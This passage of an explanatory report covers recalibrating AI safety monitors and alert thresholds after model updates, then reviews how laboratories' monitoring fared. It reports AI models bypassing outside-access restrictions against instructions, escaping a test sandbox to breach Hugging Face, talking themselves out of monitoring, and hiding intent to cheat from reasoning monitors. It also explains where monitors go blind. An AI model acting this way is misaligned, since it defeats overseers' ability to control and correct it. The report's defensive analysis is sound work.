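In the example, the team could use a normal value of 100, a slack of 2.5 and a limit of 25. A lasting rise to 105 would add an average of 2.5 a week to the sum, so the alarm would come after about ten weeks instead of 44. False alarms would occur about once every 900 weeks if the readings are independent and follow a bell curve.

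When the harm rate grows by 1% a week, the sum stays at 0 for two weeks and then rises faster and faster. The table shows every second week, again without random variation.

| Week | Reading | Added that week | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 103.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 105.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 107.2 | 4.7 | 13.1 |
| 9 | 109.4 | 6.9 | 25.7 |

The alarm fires in week 9, when the harm rate is only 9% above its starting point. It catches the rise because the normal value stays at 100. If the team replaced that value each week with the mean of the previous four weeks, the week 9 reading would be 2.7 above normal, barely more than the slack.

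The normal value does not have to come from past data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a CUSUM for the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. It takes a conventional limit of 0.1 as the normal value, adds a slack of 0.01, and raises an alert when the accumulated excess passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.12 would trigger an alert on the 11th observation, and a steady gap of 0.16 would trigger one on the third. A gap that grew from 0.02 to 0.10 would never trigger one, because it would not exceed the limit. The researchers tested the method only on simulated drift.

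CUSUM can also track a measure of how different two sets of data are. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study that did this with audio recordings used to detect Covid-19. The study compared successive windows of data and added up the differences.

The evidence for CUSUM on safety classifiers is promising but inconsistent. In a simulation, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* compared CUSUM with a test for differences between two windows of scores. CUSUM reliably detected a change when as little as 4% of the stream was shifted data, while the window test needed 20%. With 12% shifted data, CUSUM took 88 steps to raise an alarm and the window test took 1,421. But with 4%, CUSUM took 931 steps.

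CUSUM's false alarms were a bigger concern. When the mix of scores had heavier tails, its false-alarm rate reached 100% in one run but rose only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. The researchers did not reconcile the two results, and they do not claim that CUSUM is robust. A team should therefore test the limit on its own past traffic before relying on it.

### False alarms over a year

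A test that rarely raises a false alarm is still likely to raise at least one if it is repeated often enough. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in T independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)^T, where α is the false-alarm probability of each test. Over a year of weekly tests, that chance is about 93% when α is 5% and about 41% when α is 1%.

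Updating the window doesn't solve this. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that tests on rolling windows don't control the false-alarm rate over continuous monitoring. ADWIN, which adjusts the size of its window, guarantees a limit on false alarms within one window but not over the whole stream. The paper proposes PITMonitor, a test that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, no matter how long it runs.

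That guarantee holds only while the property being tested stays the same. If the security firm's arrival changes the traffic, an alarm is statistically correct, but someone still has to decide whether the change matters.

### A rolling baseline with a fixed limit

Rolling baselines miss slow change, and fixed ones keep setting off alerts for changes the team has accepted, so it makes sense to run two alarms on the same reading. The first fires when the harm rate is 10% above the mean of the previous four weeks. It catches sudden changes and adjusts to a new level on its own. With the week-to-week variation in the example, it would give about two false alarms a year.

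The second alarm fires when the rate is, say, 25% above its value at the last full review, however gradually it rose. Growth of 1% a week would cross this limit in week 23, and growth of 0.5% a week in week 45. A CUSUM with the settings above would fire in weeks 9 and 15 respectively, but the team would have to choose a slack and check it for false alarms. With either method, the reference value must not update automatically. If the traffic has changed for a good reason, a person can move the limit after checking the monitor.

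The right limit depends on what the organisation can tolerate, such as how many alerts its reviewers can read or how many harmful conversations it is prepared to miss. A limit on the rate alone may not be enough for a growing service, because if the number of conversations doubles and the harm rate stays the same, the number of harmful conversations also doubles.

Both alarms still depend on what the monitor catches. Suppose harmful conversations grow by 1% a week while the detection rate falls at a matching pace, from 75% to 45% over a year. Reviewers would confirm the same number of cases every week and neither alarm would fire, even though the actual number of harmful conversations had risen by 68%. To detect the decline, the team would have to run the monitor on stored examples already known to be harmful.

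## Checking and resetting a threshold after a change

A team can revalidate a monitor after a change in five steps:

1. Run the stored harmless examples through the new configuration and collect their scores.
2. Count how many reach the current threshold, and compare that share with the target false-positive rate.
3. Run held-out harmful examples through the new configuration, and compare the detection rate with the old one.
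4. If either rate is off, reset the threshold or retrain the monitor, then measure both rates again.
5. Record the result.

The first two steps need no new labels. The third is harder because harmful examples are scarce, and the fourth depends on what went wrong.

### How many harmless examples

The team needs the text of its stored examples, and it needs enough of them. Berlin derives a planning rule from the chance variation in a count. If the true false-positive rate is a small number p and the team scores n independent examples, the measured rate will be within about 2√(p/n) of p in 95% of samples. To keep that margin to a fraction r of the rate, the team sets 2√(p/n) equal to r × p and solves for n:

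n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

To measure a 1% rate to within 25%, the team needs 4 / (0.25² × 0.01), or 6,400 harmless examples. If the rate hasn't changed, about 64 of them should reach the threshold, though any count from 48 to 80 is compatible with no change. Measuring the same rate to within 10% takes 40,000 examples, and measuring a 0.1% rate to within 25% takes 64,000. A 25% margin requires about 64 examples that reach the threshold whatever the rate, so a rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many examples to measure.

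In the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, an update that adds 0.5 to every score would push about 217 of the 6,400 examples over the threshold. An update that subtracts 0.5 would leave only 15 above it, and neither count could plausibly be chance. With 1,000 examples, the team would expect 10 above the threshold and would have to accept any count from 4 to 16 as normal variation. It would still notice a rise to 34, but it couldn't tell a fall to 5, half the intended rate, from chance.

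The rule assumes that the examples are independent. A thousand prompts written from one template tend to cross the threshold together, so they give much less information than a thousand unrelated ones.

The text of stored examples stays the same, so they isolate the effect of a new model or scorer but can't reveal a change in the traffic. If the security firm from the earlier example signed up after the team stored its examples, the count could stay at 64 while the real false-positive rate doubled. The team then needs a fresh sample of current traffic, which will contain some harmful conversations that nobody has labelled. Reviewers only have to read the sampled conversations above the threshold and remove the harmful ones. Skipping this review raises the measured false-positive rate from 1% to 1.07% if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and to 1.74% if one in 100 is.

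### Checks that need no new labels

With a strict target, a direct count depends on the few examples near the threshold. Shire and Kim tested an alternative that uses all the stored scores, which they call the estimated-rate check. It takes the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update (μ₀ and σ₀) and after it (μ₁ and σ₁), treats both sets as bell curves, and calculates how much the false-positive rate at the old threshold T should have changed:

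estimated change = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

The check flags a result of at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier example, where an update raised the mean from 0 to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the result is about 4.6. Real scores often have heavier tails than a bell curve, but this makes the numerator and denominator wrong in the same direction, so some of the error cancels.

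Shire and Kim compared several checks on the 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer in their first phase. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-positive rate on separate harmless prompts had at least doubled or halved. Averaged over redraws of the prompts, about 103 combinations were damaged and 53 were sound.

| Check | What it looks at | Damaged cases flagged | Sound cases cleared |
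|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | Mean and spread of harmless scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | Harmless scores at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Any difference between old and new harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule | Ranking of labelled harmful and harmless prompts | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule, which applies Duan's two criteria for a stale probe, missed nearly all the stale thresholds because these updates hardly changed the ranking of scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises false alarms instead. It checks whether two sets of scores could come from the same distribution, so it also picks up changes far below the threshold that have no effect on alerts. A team that relied on it would have investigated about 24 of the 53 cases where the threshold was still sound.

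Shire and Kim also tried average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method other researchers developed to predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. It flagged only 47.9% of the damaged cases, but it ranked damaged cases above sound ones slightly better than the estimated-rate check did (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952). A different cutoff might therefore have made ATC much more useful, which suggests that methods for checking thresholds can also have badly placed thresholds.

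Comparing the two models' internal states directly is no substitute for rechecking the threshold. A common similarity measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), equals 1 when two sets of internal states are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. Between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled. CKA ignores rotation, but a rotation can change a probe's scores because the probe reads one fixed direction.

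The estimated-rate check and the direct count performed about equally well with 1,000 stored examples. With only 200, the estimated-rate check was better at telling damaged cases from sound ones, presumably because so few examples scored above the threshold. A team with several thousand examples can count directly, which also avoids any assumption about how the scores are distributed.

The estimate's accuracy varied. When Qwen2.5 went from base to chat model, it caught about one in three of the few damaged layers. On Shire and Kim's own fine-tunes, it flagged 95.9% of damaged cases and cleared 98.8% of sound ones. But when they removed test prompts that overlapped with the training data, the share of sound cases it cleared in the safety fine-tunes fell from 98.7% to 78.4%, and they could not explain why. When they shifted the scores artificially, it cleared only 56.8%. A flag from this check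 is a good reason to measure the rate on more examples before changing the threshold.

### Which monitors to check first

Rescoring one monitor takes little work, but a company might serve hundreds of fine-tuned versions of a model, each with several probes. To help decide which probes to check first, Duan trained a predictor that estimates, before anyone evaluates the updated model, how far each probe's AUROC will fall.

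The predictor uses basic facts about each case, such as the type of update, the monitor's task and the layer. It also uses the probe's accuracy on the original model and measures of how clearly that model's internal states separate the two classes. Basic facts alone gave a rank correlation of 0.669 between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Using all the features raised the correlation to 0.703, and most of the gain came from the measures of internal states.

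A simple lookup table that predicts each new case's change as the average for similar past cases can also do well. Duan therefore compared the predictor with the best of eight such tables on cases held out of training.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

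Duan set a gain of 0.05 as the standard for success, and the predictor met it in every row except the one for a new model. That row is a weak test because there were only two models, so the predictor had just one to learn from. If a team could recheck only 30% of the cases, the predictor would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large falls in AUROC than a lookup table or random choice.

Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification". The predictor also forecasts only changes in ranking, so a low predicted risk is no reason to skip the harmless examples. It is more useful for deciding where to use scarce labelled examples and reviewers' time.

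### Why misses need their own check

A monitor can pass a check on harmless examples and still miss most harmful cases. In the earlier example of a weakened signal, the false-positive rate stayed at 1% while the detection rate fell from 75% to 37%. No number of harmless examples would have revealed the drop, because only the scores for harmful examples had changed.

The team therefore needs harmful examples that it did not use to train the monitor. Fewer will do because a detection rate is usually much larger than 1%. If the true rate is 75%, a test on 100 examples will normally measure it to within about 9 percentage points, which is close enough to notice a fall to 57%.

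An overall detection rate can also hide a drop in detection of one kind of harm. Shire and Kim tested this with updates they had trained to lower a probe's scores for one category of harmful prompt. In three of these updates, detection of that category fell by at least ten percentage points, but neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check flagged them. They then tested each of three categories with its own set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts. These tests revealed the drop in all three updates, and in five others where detection had fallen by at least ten points.

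That result is encouraging but preliminary. Shire and Kim designed the check after seeing how the updates behaved, and they chose its cutoff so that it raised no false alarms on their clean updates. The sets were also too small to measure a loss precisely, and the estimated loss was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in only 5 of 9 cases. The check also covers only the categories that somebody thought to include.

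Stored harmful examples come from attacks the team already knows about, so to find new kinds of misses, reviewers have to read some of the conversations that the monitor did not flag. If reviewers at the hypothetical service read a random 5% of unflagged conversations, they would find about 12 of the 250 missed cases each day at the original threshold. After the downward shift, the monitor misses 431 cases a day, and the reviewers would find about 22. Dividing the number found by 5% gives an estimate of all the missed cases. Adding the confirmed alerts to that estimate gives the estimated total of harmful cases, and the detection rate is the confirmed alerts divided by that total. One day's count can easily be off by three or four, but several days near 22 would be hard to explain by chance.

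Reviewing 5% of unflagged traffic means reading nearly 50,000 conversations a day, more than four times the number of alerts. Reviewing 0.5% reduces this to about 5,000, but the team then needs about a month to see a clear difference between the roughly 35 missed cases found at the original threshold and the 60 found after the shift.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more here than in the alert queue. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, the 5% review produces about 50 false finds a day alongside the 12 real ones. The same problem arises if a language model does the first reading. Someone has to check each apparent miss again before the team uses the count.

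The team can read fewer conversations by concentrating on those that score just below the threshold. With the bell curves used earlier, 203 of the 250 missed cases fall within one point of the threshold, along with only about 82,000 harmless conversations. Reading 5% of this band, or about 4,100 conversations a day, finds about 10 missed cases. But an attack that the monitor doesn't recognise at all could score much lower, so the team should still read a small random sample of the conversations below this band.

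### Continuous calibration monitoring

A steady supply of reviewed cases also lets a team watch for changes that nobody has announced. PITMonitor, the method that *When Your Model Stops Working* proposed in March 2026, tests whether a model's predicted probabilities keep the same relation to what actually happens. ("Calibration" has its probability sense here.) It processes each new outcome as follows:

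1. Convert the outcome to a number between 0 and 1, namely the probability that the model had given to a result that low or lower. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform, or PIT.
2. Find where the number ranks among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every position is equally likely.
3. Settle a bet on that position. Before each outcome, the method spreads an imaginary stake over 100 ranges of positions, with more on the ranges where past outcomes fell most often. If every position is equally likely, the bets break even on average. If new outcomes cluster in a few ranges, the bets start to pay.
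4. Raise an alarm if the winnings reach 1/α times the original stake, which is 20 times for a false-alarm limit of 5%.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair bets. A gambler who starts with one unit and only makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. Because nobody knows when a change will come, PITMonitor divides its one unit among bets that start at every possible time.

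The paper's simulations used 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 readings before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. It needed an average of 77 readings to detect an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in one part of the input range and then spread.

ADWIN, the window-based method described earlier, was better on every measure in this test. It raised false alarms in 0.9% of streams, and its average delays were 27, 27 and 115 readings. The low false-alarm rate was observed in 2,500 readings and is not guaranteed. Four of the other six methods raised false alarms in more than 90% of the streams, although they ran on default settings, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

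PITMonitor suits AI monitors less well than weather or sales forecasts, where the outcome always becomes known. It requires the outcome of each case, so a team could use it only on conversations that reviewers have read. The tests covered only forecasts of a quantity, not yes-or-no judgements such as "harmful". The method also raises an alarm when predictions improve, and it can be slow to react after a long stable period because its bets still reflect the old pattern. Its guarantee assumes that the data stream is stable before the change, which may not be true of traffic with a strong weekly cycle.

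In principle, a team could feed it the monitor's raw scores, which need no labels, but it would then tend to raise an alarm over any lasting change in the traffic, even a harmless one.

### Resetting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed but the monitor still separates harmful cases from harmless ones, the simplest fix is to reset the threshold by applying the original method to the new scores of the team's harmless examples. Berlin's fixed score scale has the same effect on every threshold at once.

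Shire and Kim reset the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts in each of the nine comparisons in their first phase. The false-positive rate, measured on separate prompts, returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting with 1,000 fresh prompts from the same source brought it to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. None of the nine updates had caused under-alerting, but resetting also corrected artificial shifts in both directions.

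These ratios are averages over many redraws of the prompts, and a single reset is much less exact. Shire and Kim calculated that a reset on 1,000 harmless examples gives a rate with a standard deviation of about 31% of the target. A team that aims for 1% would usually end up between 0.4% and 1.6%. With 6,400 examples, the range narrows to about 0.75% to 1.25%.

Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate, but the detection rate then depends on the updated model. Across the nine comparisons, detection after the reset ranged from 35% to 72%. For Mistral's change from base to chat model, the reset cut the false-positive rate from 15% to about 1%, but it also cut detection from 79% to 35%, slightly below the 40% before the update. Detection also ended below its pre-update level for the same update on the second dataset, but in the other seven comparisons it stayed close to that level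 or rose.

The stored examples must still resemble the service's harmless traffic. Shire and Kim cite *The base case*, one of the anonymous submissions described earlier, which found that resetting the threshold with examples from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. The team must also protect the stored examples from tampering, since they determine the threshold.

### The disagreement over realignment

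Realignment keeps the existing probe and threshold but changes the probe's input. The team runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a mathematical map from each of the new model's internal states to the matching state in the old model. During monitoring, the map converts every new state before the probe scores it. The prompts don't need labels, but fitting the map requires the old model or its saved internal states.

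Duan recommends realignment as the default repair. In a test of 216 combinations of model, monitor, update and other settings, 105 needed no repair and realignment repaired the other 111. Duan never needed the more demanding repairs prepared for the test, which went up to full retraining. Maps built from random rotations or mismatched pairs of states made the ranking much worse, so the successful maps had captured a real relation between the models.

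A repair counted as a success if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but many results far exceeded it. The privacy monitor, which had degraded most, returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

Shire and Kim got very different results when they measured the false-positive rate after realignment. They tested nine first-phase comparisons, nine second-phase updates and nine fine-tunes of their own. When they fitted the map with ridge regression, a standard method that discourages large coefficients, the rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. Orthogonal Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections of the centred states, did better, but the rate was still off by that much in six of the first-phase comparisons, four of the second-phase updates and three of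 the fine-tunes.

Both findings can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose realignment restores the original order in the hypothetical service but multiplies every score by 0.8. AUROC returns to its original value of 0.983. But at the old threshold of 2.326, the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.18%, and the monitor catches 54% of harmful conversations instead of 75%.

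Ridge regression could plausibly cause this kind of squeeze, because its predictions tend to be closer to the average than the real values are. Shire and Kim considered that explanation, but one of the predictions they based on it failed and another held, so the cause remains uncertain. Duan doesn't say which method produced the successful maps, which makes a direct comparison harder.

The two studies also started from different problems. Duan repaired probes that had become worse at ranking, whereas Shire and Kim's probes still ranked prompts well, so realignment had no ranking damage to fix and could only disturb the scores. In their second phase, six of the nine updates left the false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 of its old value. The ridge map then moved the rate outside that range for all nine updates, spoiling six thresholds that had been roughly right.

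Realignment therefore makes sense for a probe whose AUROC has fallen, as long as the team then measures the false-positive rate and resets the threshold if needed. If the AUROC is still high, resetting the threshold alone is simpler and, on this evidence, more accurate.

### Restandardisation

A probe like Shire and Kim's standardises each entry of the internal state before applying its weights, subtracting the entry's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Both values come from running the probe's training prompts through the old model. Restandardisation recalculates them on the new model and keeps the weights and threshold.

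The result depends heavily on the prompts the team uses for the recalculation. With the probe's original training prompts, half of which were harmful, the false-positive rate was between 1.01 and 1.71 times the target in the nine first-phase comparisons. With a sample of traffic in which 1% of prompts were harmful, the rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on one dataset and more than 20 times on the other. In eight of the nine comparisons, this was worse than no repair.

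Most of this comes from the difference in averages. The average of a training set that is half harmful lies midway between the harmful and harmless groups, while the average of ordinary traffic lies almost exactly on the harmless group. If the team subtracts the traffic average instead of the training average, every score rises by half the distance between the groups. In the hypothetical service, that distance is 3, so scores would rise by 1.5 and the monitor would flag about 20% of harmless conversations. Using a sample with a larger share of harmful prompts than the training set would lower the scores instead, and the monitor would alert too rarely.

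### Transfer by rank

Transfer by rank uses unlabelled traffic to move the threshold. If 1.5% of a sample scored above the old threshold on the old model, the team sets the new threshold so that 1.5% of the sample scores above it on the new model. When Shire and Kim tried this on traffic with 1% harmful prompts before and after the update, the false-positive rate was between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target. The method was almost as accurate as resetting the threshold on harmless examples.

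Resetting the threshold to flag the same share of prompts as before fails when the share of harmful prompts changes between the two samples. If that share rises, the extra harmful prompts fill the top of the ranking and push the threshold up. When it rose from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate on one dataset fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts. When a quarter of the new sample was harmful, the probe caught no more than 7% on either dataset. If a wave of attacks comes in the week of an update, the reset monitor could therefore miss most of them.

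A team can run the same prompts through the old and new models so that the share of harmful prompts stays the same. This requires access to the old model or its saved scores, and permission to keep users' prompts.

Another variant keeps the threshold the same number of standard deviations above the average score. Shire and Kim tried it on a different kind of detector, which scores a prompt by its similarity to stored examples. With Qwen2.5 as the monitored model, the detection rate fell to 0.3% or less in most of the layers they tested. With Mistral, the false-positive rate was between 3 and 55 times its target. Setting the threshold by counting how many harmless examples score above it avoids this problem because it doesn't assume the scores follow a particular distribution.

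### Retraining and recording

If the detection rate is still too low after a reset, the team needs a better monitor. If the monitor is a probe, the team can try realigning it before training a new one on labelled examples from the updated model. A new probe has a new scale, so the old threshold does not apply to it. The team should set the new threshold on held-out harmless examples, because a probe usually separates its own training examples better than new ones. The team then has to repeat the detection test on held-out harmful examples.

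The record should contain the measurements as well as the decision. For the upward shift in the example, it might state that 64 of 6,400 harmless examples reached the threshold before the update and 217 after it, that the team raised the threshold from 2.326 to 2.826, and that 64 examples reached the new one. It should also name the versions of the model, scorer and prompts, describe where the examples came from, and give the number of harmful examples tested and caught. The record should include the same figures even if the team left the threshold alone, so that the next engineer knows when somebody last confirmed the threshold and can compare later versions with the original target as well as the previous version.

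## How AI laboratories' alarms have fared as their models changed

AI companies have published several accounts of alarms that failed when a model changed, for three different reasons. Sometimes no monitor covered the new behaviour, so there was no threshold to become outdated. In other cases a monitor or test was running, but its threshold or contents suited an earlier model. Occasionally someone recalibrated the measurement scale, which changed the meaning of every limit set on that scale.

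Most of the known cases are gaps in coverage, partly because of what companies choose to publish. A company can admit that no monitor was running without revealing how its monitors work, but publishing a threshold, with its error rates before and after an update, would show attackers how much they could do without setting off an alert. Public reports rarely include such figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the stale thresholds that Shire and Kim measured in small open models are common at large laboratories.

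### Long-running models

In July 2026, OpenAI described problems with an unreleased model built to work on its own for very long periods. The blogger thezvi quotes the account at length in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's "existing deployment evaluations had not captured". OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

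In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions in the benchmark it was working on called for a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, which had led earlier models to give up.

Those earlier models therefore made a poor baseline. A clean result could mean that a model respected the restriction or that it had stopped trying, and the difference didn't matter until a more persistent model arrived. The main problem was that no test covered the behaviour, but the case also shows that a test result can go out of date even if the test hasn't changed.

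In another case, each of the model's steps looked acceptable on its own, but together they led to an outcome that OpenAI would not have approved. The company concluded that monitoring long tasks also requires asking "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" It added active monitoring that can pause a session and notify the user.

Longer sessions also produce more false alarms per session when a monitor scores each action separately. Suppose its threshold flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and the scores are independent. In sessions of 20 actions, about 2% of harmless sessions trigger an alert. In sessions of 2,000 actions, about 86% do, even though individual actions score no higher than before. To get back to 2%, the team would have to raise the threshold until it flagged only 0.001% of harmless actions, and a model that did harm through many mildly suspicious steps could then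 go unnoticed. Scoring whole sequences avoids this problem, but the team needs a new baseline of long, harmless sessions.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only behaviour OpenAI already knew about. thezvi objects that OpenAI doesn't explain why the earlier system caught the incidents only afterwards, or how the new one would catch behaviour that nobody expects.

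### The Hugging Face incident

In the same month, OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Changing an alert threshold could not have helped, because OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on that test, according to a later company statement that RBC-Ukraine reproduces in *ШІ може зламати систему зсередини*.

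OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains how the gap arose. The company did not monitor every training or inference run that used tools. It had concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task. It considered these the highest-risk workloads because they could combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, networks and sensitive systems.

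A test inside a sandbox presumably looked safer than a coding agent with access to company systems. Ranking the workloads' risk this way was reasonable as long as models couldn't escape the sandbox. Once they could, the ranking was out of date, even though it contained no number to recalculate.

Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and the company was reviewing only 0.2% of the traffic that contained those incidents, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). A sample that small can be used to estimate how often a common behaviour occurs, but it will probably miss a rare one. If the sample is random, it has a 1 in 500 chance of including an incident that appears in a single transcript. The incident would have to spread over about 350 transcripts before the chance of seeing at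 least one of them reached 50%.

Monitoring coverage can also shrink after a team has set it up. OpenAI found several cases in which ordinary engineering work left new workloads unmonitored, and it acknowledges a gap in how it enforced its monitoring requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in the system as it stood in July. They have not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

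### OpenAI's October system

By October 2026, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring into the four-layer system that it presents in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit describes the layers, which OpenAI numbers from 0 to 3:

- **Layer 0** consists of activation probes. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of more false alarms, and passes on a random 5% of the activity that they don't flag.
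- **Layer 1** is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
- **Layer 2** is an investigative agent. It can read the transcripts, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.
- **Layer 3** compares the transcripts of sensitive workloads with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person.

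OpenAI sends its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and all internal use of its coding agent Codex, directly to the reviewer model, skipping the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes but doesn't explain further. Skipping them removes one source of stale thresholds, since a training run continually changes the model's weights, but it also means the reviewer model has to check everything.

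OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this warning would have given its staff time to stop the agents.

Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that the replay is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also expanded the system after the incident and in response to it, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. Replaying one attack also doesn't measure false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every session would have raised an alert in time too.

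A live detection in September is better evidence, because the incident was new to the monitors. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The Tribune reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The incident shows that monitors and reviewers can catch a breach, but not how often they do, because the number of undetected incidents is unknown.

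The 30-hour margin also depends on how fast the agents worked. In August, OpenAI generally aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing concerning activity. If a later model needed a tenth of the time to get from the sandbox to an outside system, an alert after 30 minutes would leave about two and a half hours to respond. If it needed a hundredth of the time, it would reach the outside system in about 18 minutes, before the alert. The 30-minute target therefore has to be checked again when models get faster.

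### Coverage defined by named models

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. That much overhead gives a company good reason to decide which models need monitoring, and OpenAI has done so by comparing each model with a specific named model.

| Date of the account | Models covered | Activity covered |
|---|---|---|
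| August 2026 | "Sol capability or higher" | Reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools |
| August 2026 | Astra | All inference with tools |
| October 2026 | At least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Every reinforcement learning run and evaluation |
| October 2026 | More capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking | Most workloads |

All internal Codex traffic is also covered, whichever model it uses. The August entries come from OpenAI and the October entries from The Tribune. OpenAI added the second rule after it determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The extra protection therefore depended on someone assessing the new model and then changing the rule.

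Naming a model in a rule, rather than using a phrase such as "our latest models", sets a fixed baseline. The standard doesn't rise as new models appear, so every model above it stays covered. But names also go out of date. The August rule gave no version number for Sol, and by October OpenAI was using a model called GPT-6.1 Sol, so an engineer who reads the rule later has to find out which Sol it refers to.

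The comparison is also hard because capability has many dimensions. Suppose a company trains a small model for security work. It scores below Astra on mathematics and writing but finds software vulnerabilities just as well. If the company compares models by their average score, it won't apply its strictest monitoring to this one, even though the model has the skill that made the monitoring necessary. A rule that names Astra therefore also needs to specify which tests decide whether another model is at least as capable, and what Astra scored on them. The company would also have to keep Astra available, or at least keep its full test results, so that future teams can compare new models with it.

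OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses a broader description, saying that the company monitors "frontier models" in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. This is simpler to apply to a new release, but the meaning of "frontier" changes as models improve. A model that counts as frontier today could drop out of the category next year without becoming less dangerous.

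### When reasoning becomes harder to read

Several layers of OpenAI's system depend on the chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can use a model's reasoning and actions to detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

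In March 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reported that models often clearly stated their intent to misbehave in their reasoning, sometimes with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second language model could flag these statements. Penalising such thoughts during training did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this could change if agents learned to reshape their reasoning when they knew someone was watching.

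By November 2026, OpenAI was proposing industry-wide limits on AI capability. It wanted the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) attributes this to OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

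A change in how OpenAI's models work may also make them harder to monitor. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI altered its architecture so that models can think for longer before they produce each piece of their chain of thought. This seems to make them more capable, but it could also make their written reasoning sparser and harder to follow. The article reports this concern but does not measure how much monitors now miss.

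The effect on a monitor tuned on earlier models is easy to work out under some assumptions. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful sessions in which the model states its intent, and 40% of those in which only the actions give it away. If the older model states its intent in 80% of harmful sessions, the detection rate is:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

If the newer model does so in only 30% of them, the detection rate falls to:

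0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%

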